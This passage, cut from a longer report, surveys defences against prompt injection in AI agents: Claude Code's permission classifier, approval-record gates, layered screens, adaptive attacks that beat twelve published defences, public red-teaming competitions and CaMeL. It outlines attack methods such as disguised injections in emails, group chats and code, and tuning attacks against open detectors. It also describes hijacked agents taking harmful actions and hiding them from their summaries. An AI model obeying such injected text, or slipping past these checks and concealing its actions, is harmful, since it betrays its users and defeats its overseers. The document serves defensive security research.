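2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
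3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools.

The classifier starts with a fast stage, which answers yes or no in a single token and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, a reasoning stage reads the same input again and thinks it through before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates of the fast stage alone and of both stages together:

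| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the fast stage had flagged, or 95%. It also cleared about 39 of the 982 attempts at data theft, or 4%. This is a good tradeoff for a programming agent that makes thousands of harmless calls.

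The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes, and none of the three sets directly measures resistance to injection. The synthetic attempts at data theft come closest to what an injected instruction might cause.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a classifier might treat "deal with the supplier emails" as permission to forward an invoice.

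When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input, or stops if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, but a hijacked agent also gets several attempts.

An agent can also pass work to a helper agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. An injected task would then look authorised to the classifier that monitors the helper. To prevent this, Claude Code checks the instructions when the agent hands over the work.

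*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that had a clear goal but left the target, scope or risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. One reason was that edits inside the project (the second tier) skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something, and agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the usual command was unavailable. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

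Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's much lower rates. The problem with file edits applies more widely, though. An application can safely exempt a function from the call check only if that function can't do the same harm as the functions it does check.

### The classifier and human approvers

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured, missed most of these commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

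The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would block harmless ones.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

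Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added. In late August, a security researcher reported attacks on auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

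### Checking calls against trusted records

A checker that doesn't read tool results can still use facts that the application looks up itself. Anthropic added such facts to its classifier's input after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. For a call that sends code somewhere, for example, the input now includes whether the destination is public or private. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

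*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that shows the approver a command's effects in a sandbox. In one example, a user asks Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote part of the source code. A short report of the changed files gave the approver enough evidence to block the command. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

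In other settings, the most useful fact is whether someone has authorised the action. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that manage computer networks. The agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and chooses one of six simulated functions, the most dangerous of which changes the network's configuration. Some attacks openly tell the agent to ignore the rules, while others falsely claim that a manager or supplier has approved the change. In ten scenarios the change really has been approved, so a defence that blocks every change fails them.

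They compared several defences, including these three:

- **Model judge:** The same model that proposed the call checks it in a second pass. It reads the operator's task, the call and a general policy, but not the ticket or the approval record.
- **Fixed block:** The application refuses every configuration change.
- **Policy gate:** Ordinary code looks up the approval record. It allows a change only if the record is approved, has a change number, is within its maintenance window, and matches the function, device and exact change in the call. Otherwise the application does something harmless, such as fetching logs.

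| Defence | Unsafe actions in 240 attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 100% |
| Model judge | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Fixed block | 5.00% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0.00% | 100% |

The fixed block failed on 12 attacks that asked for confidential details of the network's layout, because it covered only configuration changes. The model judge's result depended heavily on the model, with unsafe action rates of 28.75% for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.25% for Mistral-7B and zero for Llama3.1-8B.

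Only the gate could read the approval record, so the comparison does not show that code is better than a model at judging the same evidence. The design also nearly guarantees the gate's perfect score, because the attacks could change the ticket but not the record, and the gate refuses any configuration change without a valid record. The result therefore confirms that the rule works if the records are correct. Shayoni and colleagues state this condition and note that they tested only single-step tasks and small models.

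A similar gate for the office assistant could check a payment against the company's list of suppliers and their account numbers. This would also catch the false account number that a sanitizer can miss. But an ordinary reply to a supplier usually has no approval record, so the application would still need a model or a person to judge it.

### Harm that a call check misses

An attacker doesn't always need another function call. They could use the line in the sixth email to tell the assistant to report a false delivery date or recommend a more expensive product in its summary, and the user might act on it. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 worked through the text of the answer. More masked runs would not have caught these 48, because there was no call to compare. A check on the final answer could miss them too, since a summary with a false date still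 looks like what the user asked for.

In ten of the other misses, the tool results already contained information the attacker wanted. The agent used it directly, while the masked run fetched it again, so the two calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent made up the information or called a function that didn't exist.

Attackers can also spread the harm over several calls that each look reasonable. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive data, forwards it to an outsider and then erases the traces. Similarly, the user might ask the office assistant to compare a supplier's prices with competitors' prices. Reading old invoices and searching the web both fit this request, but a search query could carry a confidential price to a website the attacker controls.

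To catch this, the checker has to consider earlier calls as well as the latest. Claude Code's classifier does this to some extent. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does, not just the command that starts it. But a checker that can't read the invoices can't recognise the confidential price in the query. Labels that follow the data, like those in Microsoft's FIDES, could solve this without showing the checker any hostile text. The application could refuse any call that would send data labelled private outside the company.

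## How whole pipelines perform against fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of the results so far come from fixed tests, in which researchers attack a single stage with injections they wrote in advance. In deployment, several stages work together against attackers who can adapt, so a fixed test can make a defence look better than it is. Scoring errors in a benchmark can also make a defence look better or worse than it is.

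### Scoring errors in the agent benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found serious errors in two of the benchmarks they used. One of them, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's functions into the agent's selection, which inflated the attack success rate. With GPT-4o and no defence, 73.58% of attacks succeeded when the functions were forced, compared with 9.25% when the agent chose its own.

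The benchmark's utility score is also unreliable. Its functions return the same prepared text whatever the arguments, so the benchmark can only check which functions the agent called. Some models got a perfect score by calling every available function at every step. An agent can also get full marks for sending a payment before it checks the balance. But an agent that calls the attacker's function even once scores zero, even if it finishes the user's task.

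In AgentDojo, the errors made agents look less useful under attack than they were. Some injections overwrite information that the user's task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a particular person. The scoring program requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary plus a second message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such tasks and their scoring, utility under attack for GPT-4o without a defence rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. (Their main comparison gave 50.01% because it used a different AgentDojo attack.)

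These corrections do not make the attacks stronger. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that many existing injections are easy to identify from special tags and formatting, much as the wrappers in CASCADE's corpus revealed the correct answer. A defence can therefore score well on the corrected benchmark and still fail against an attacker who leaves out the tags.

### A stronger attack on PromptArmor and the Sanitizer

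To find out how much the weak attacks had flattered the defences, Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a test with three stages. Each stage attacks only the cases in which the earlier ones failed:

1. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's own attacks.
2. The second uses seven prepared templates that disguise the injection as harmless, trustworthy information.
3. In the third, a language model that knows how the defence works rewrites the injection over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

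The test used AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The table shows the share of all cases in which the attack first succeeded at each stage.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. In this test, it failed mostly in the second stage, where the attacker used seven templates and needed no feedback. The templates succeeded in about 70% of the cases that had survived the first stage. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the result, whereas PromptArmor has to recognise the injection before it can delete it. That is plausible, but the two defences also use different instructions, and the test didn't isolate the effect of either difference.

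The Sanitizer had stopped every attack in the fixed test, so 30% is a large change. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that its failures were non-trivial only in the third stage, but their table shows 12.5% in the second, before the attacker began to adapt. Ten rounds is also few compared with the 64 attempts per task that Chen and colleagues allowed their automated attacker. An attacker with more attempts would probably do better.

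The Sanitizer paper ran this test itself, using its own deceptive templates and adaptive attacker and a competitor's defence it chose for comparison. Someone else should repeat the comparison before developers rely on the size of the gap. The Sanitizer's own 30% is easier to trust, because the paper had no reason to exaggerate it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive adaptive test, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences and defeated all of them, though the developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most. For each defence, they picked the type of automated attack they thought most likely to work, and they also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

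| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Tests that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 76% or 95% for MELON |

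RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, so they matter less here. The other results cover many components that a screening pipeline might use. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own evaluation and the benchmarks differ. PIGuard's 71% may also reflect a tendency to flag more text, since it flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts in Mozilla.ai's test. Attacks can succeed more often than the automated results suggest. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

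Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so their table does not show how often an attack would beat a whole pipeline. They report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, and they expect that stacking more detectors would help little, but they consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Dong and colleagues' probes still detected injections found by a search that aimed only to fool the agent. When Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker the detector's scores, it learned to beat both the agent and the detector. An extra layer therefore adds the most protection against an attacker who doesn't know about it or can't test attacks against it.

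### How far real attackers resemble these ones

A defender could object that the attackers in these tests had far more attempts and knowledge than most real ones. The automated search received each detector's confidence score after every try, while a stranger who emails the office assistant usually gets no answer. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they say they did not aim to study how hard each defence is to break. Their 95% figure therefore does not predict that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would work. The surveys of public web pages also found mostly copied templates, which even simple rules can catch.

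Attacks can succeed without full knowledge of the defence. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing its neutral prompt, but the search beat it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. PromptArmor lost most of its cases to prewritten templates. The human participants also had limited information about the systems they attacked and limited feedback from them.

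Prompt Guard and PIGuard are open detectors, so an attacker who can't make enough attempts against the target can run them privately, revise an email until it passes and send only the finished version. The target's mail system would record a single attempt. This works less well against a private detector, or when the attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses.

The objection is a good reason not to treat adaptive results as forecasts of how often users will suffer an attack, but it does not justify letting a detector alone guard a function that sends money, because one success could be worth several days of preparation to an attacker. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence should not count as secure in the way that encryption does if it can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

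### LivePI's two layers around a working agent

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a combination of defences on OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands and handle files and messages. The agent ran on a virtual machine with live test accounts for email and group chats, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks had five goals: to send out information about wallet files, switch off the firewall, run a hostile script, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency. A language model judged the outcomes using evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

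Without the added defence, success depended heavily on where the injection arrived. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among five models.

| Source of the injection | Cases | GPT-5.3-Codex | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Local document | 50 | 34% | 0% to 50% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2% to 20% |
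| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| Total | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7% to 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks succeeded because OpenClaw labelled every group message as if the user had written it, although it labelled function results correctly. Any member of the group could therefore give the agent orders. This fault accounts for 15 of the 46 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. It lies in how the application assembles the model's input, and correcting the label would probably prevent more of these attacks than adding a classifier.

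Zhao and colleagues then added two layers:

- **Prompt screen:** Before the model reads anything, fixed rules look for six kinds of pattern, including attempts to override instructions, impersonate an authority or send out secrets.
- **Call check:** Before a function runs, other rules examine its name and arguments, the first layer's findings, and whether the session has already touched sensitive data. They allow the call, refer it to a person or block it. If several rules apply, the strictest wins.

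With both layers, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the layers separately, so each layer's contribution can only be inferred from the attacks. The four repository attacks put harmful instructions in program code that runs when the agent loads it. A text screen cannot catch these, so the call check must have stopped all four. Many of the group-chat attacks were plain requests with few suspicious phrases, so the call check probably stopped most of them too.

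The 0% result applies to a narrow case. The call check included seven rules written for this test, covering areas such as wallet files, firewall settings, email and external sharing. These closely match the attackers' five goals. Zhao and colleagues say the defence is specific to their benchmark and should not count as general protection. They tested it with only one of the five models.

They also counted a call as stopped if it went to a person for approval. As with CASCADE, the true result therefore depends on how many attacks the rules blocked outright and how well people judge the ones sent to them. The published rate doesn't separate blocked calls from those sent for approval.

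The layers rarely interrupted harmless work. On 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 function calls, of which the call check referred eight to a person and blocked one, so at most about 7% of tasks were interrupted. But Zhao and colleagues point out that their special rules did not cover many of the functions these tasks used. The email rule, as they describe it, applies to reading and searching a mailbox as well as sending from it. The office assistant could therefore trigger a review with its first `read_email` call, and its user would soon face many prompts.

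### Three layers around a retrieval chatbot

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured every combination of their security layers in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. Their system is a customer-support chatbot that uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means it looks up documents in a knowledge base and adds them to the model's input. An attacker can reach it by typing into the chat or by planting text in something the knowledge base collects, such as a product review.

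The first layer checks only the user's message, using fixed patterns and a small classifier. The second labels each part of the model's input by source, tells the model which sources may give instructions, and scans the retrieved documents for known patterns. The third checks the chatbot's answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from its assigned role.

The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The third column is calculated from the single-layer results and shows the rate expected if each layer stopped the same share of attacks regardless of the other layers.

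| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Expected if independent | Harmless queries stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | | 0.0% |
| 1 | 44.2% | | 5.1% |
| 2 | 51.8% | | 1.3% |
| 3 | 38.6% | | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers together did better than they would have if their failures were independent, whereas detectors that read the same page had correlated failures. This is probably because the layers examine different things: the user's message, the retrieved documents and the finished answer. If one layer misses an attack because of where it enters, another can still examine it. This is a reason for pipeline designers to put checks at different points before adding a second detector at the same point.

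The three layers together lowered the attack success rate by 60.1 percentage points. Each layer alone lowered it by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, which add up to 79.6. The combined effect is therefore smaller than the sum of the individual contributions, not larger as Ahmed and colleagues claim.

The false-positive rates are harder to believe. A harmless query counts as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it, so adding the first layer to the other two should not reduce the rate unless some setting changed between the runs. Yet the rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the second layer lets fewer injections reach the third, but harmless queries contain no injections.

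The overall result is also weaker evidence about indirect injection than it seems. The test contained 184 direct attacks and 100 indirect ones. When the attack is in a retrieved document, the user's message is an honest question, so the first layer has nothing to find. Nearly all the improvement from 22.4% to 11.3% from adding that layer must therefore come from direct attacks. Of the 32 attacks that still succeeded against the full system, Ahmed and colleagues attribute eight to implicit instructions in retrieved documents. At least 8% of the indirect attacks got through, and the true figure may be higher because the other 24 successful attacks could include indirect ones.

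Ahmed and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and they name the lack of a test against an attacker who adapts to the defence as a limitation. At least half of the collection the test attacks came from consisted of paraphrases of other attacks in it, so the classifier may have trained on close variants of the test attacks. The counts are also inconsistent, because the three sources of attacks add up to 2,240 but the final dataset contains 2,840.

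The chatbot has no function that acts on the outside world, so its third layer only has to examine text. The office assistant would need to check function calls at that point, because checking the final summary would be too late to stop it from forwarding an invoice.

### Public competitions and system cards

Large competitions have hundreds of people trying different ideas, which a single research team cannot match. But they mostly test how well a model resists injections without a screening pipeline.

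*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through third-party content succeeded much more often than attacks typed into the conversation. For attempts to obtain confidential information, the success rates were 29.8% and 7.8% respectively. Attacks selected from the competition produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours in a single try, depending on the model. After ten tries, the share approached 100% for most models.

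*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only indirect injection, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The harmful action was also close to the agent's real task. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

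The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against two other models they succeeded in every scenario tested. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

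These participants could read the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. An attacker writing to the office assistant's user would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also warn that a low rate still matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day.

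The study's most useful result for pipeline designers concerns attacks that transfer between models. It ran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against the other models, and 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

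The model that screens tool results is often smaller and cheaper than the agent's own, so an email that can take over a strong agent may well fool the screen too. This is untested, because the competition didn't include screens, and judging a text is a different task from resisting it. Still, the risk suggests that developers should test a screen with attacks that have succeeded against the strongest model they can find.

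According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition held further rounds throughout 2026, most recently in August, and a three-week bug bounty has invited attacks on production agents. The bounty is closer to a test of whole systems, because a production agent includes the permissions and safeguards its developer added around the model.

Companies also publish injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a benchmark built from the 2025 competition, along with adaptive attacks on coding, browsing and computer use. That benchmark is mostly private to limit misuse and stop developers from training on it, so outsiders can't check the scores.

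Readers of such a report should check whether it tested the model alone or with its safeguards. If the model alone resists nearly every attack, the test cannot show what the safeguards add. Results for only the protected system don't show how the same model would perform in a product without those safeguards. They also depend on who attacks the system. No attack succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode in the test Anthropic commissioned, but in August 2026 an independent researcher demonstrated attacks that worked in most runs.

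### Separating control from data

All the pipelines above let the agent's model read outside text and then try to limit the consequences. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead splits the work between a privileged model that deals with the trusted user and restricted models that handle untrusted content. A custom Python interpreter enforces rules on what the agent may do. In the office assistant, the sixth email could affect what the summary says about delivery dates, but it should not be able to add a `send_email` call to the plan.

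In the AgentDojo comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0%, like the Sanitizer, but it completed fewer tasks.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0.00% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied CaMeL's figures from its published results, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. In their direct comparison of running times on the banking and Slack tasks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and their firewall defence took 3,348. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, while the Sanitizer used about half as many.

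On these figures the Sanitizer is clearly the better choice, but it and CaMeL reached zero for different reasons. The Sanitizer relies on a language model to recognise hostile text, and its figure rose to 30% when the attacks improved. CaMeL restricts which component can choose actions, so rewording an injection should make much less difference. Its utility was almost the same with and without an attack, which fits this explanation. However, nobody ran the three-stage test on CaMeL, and Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the twelve defences they attacked.

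The separation does not keep false facts out of the summary, since a false delivery date is still data. It also fails when the user asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier needs, because the plan then has to come from the supplier's email.
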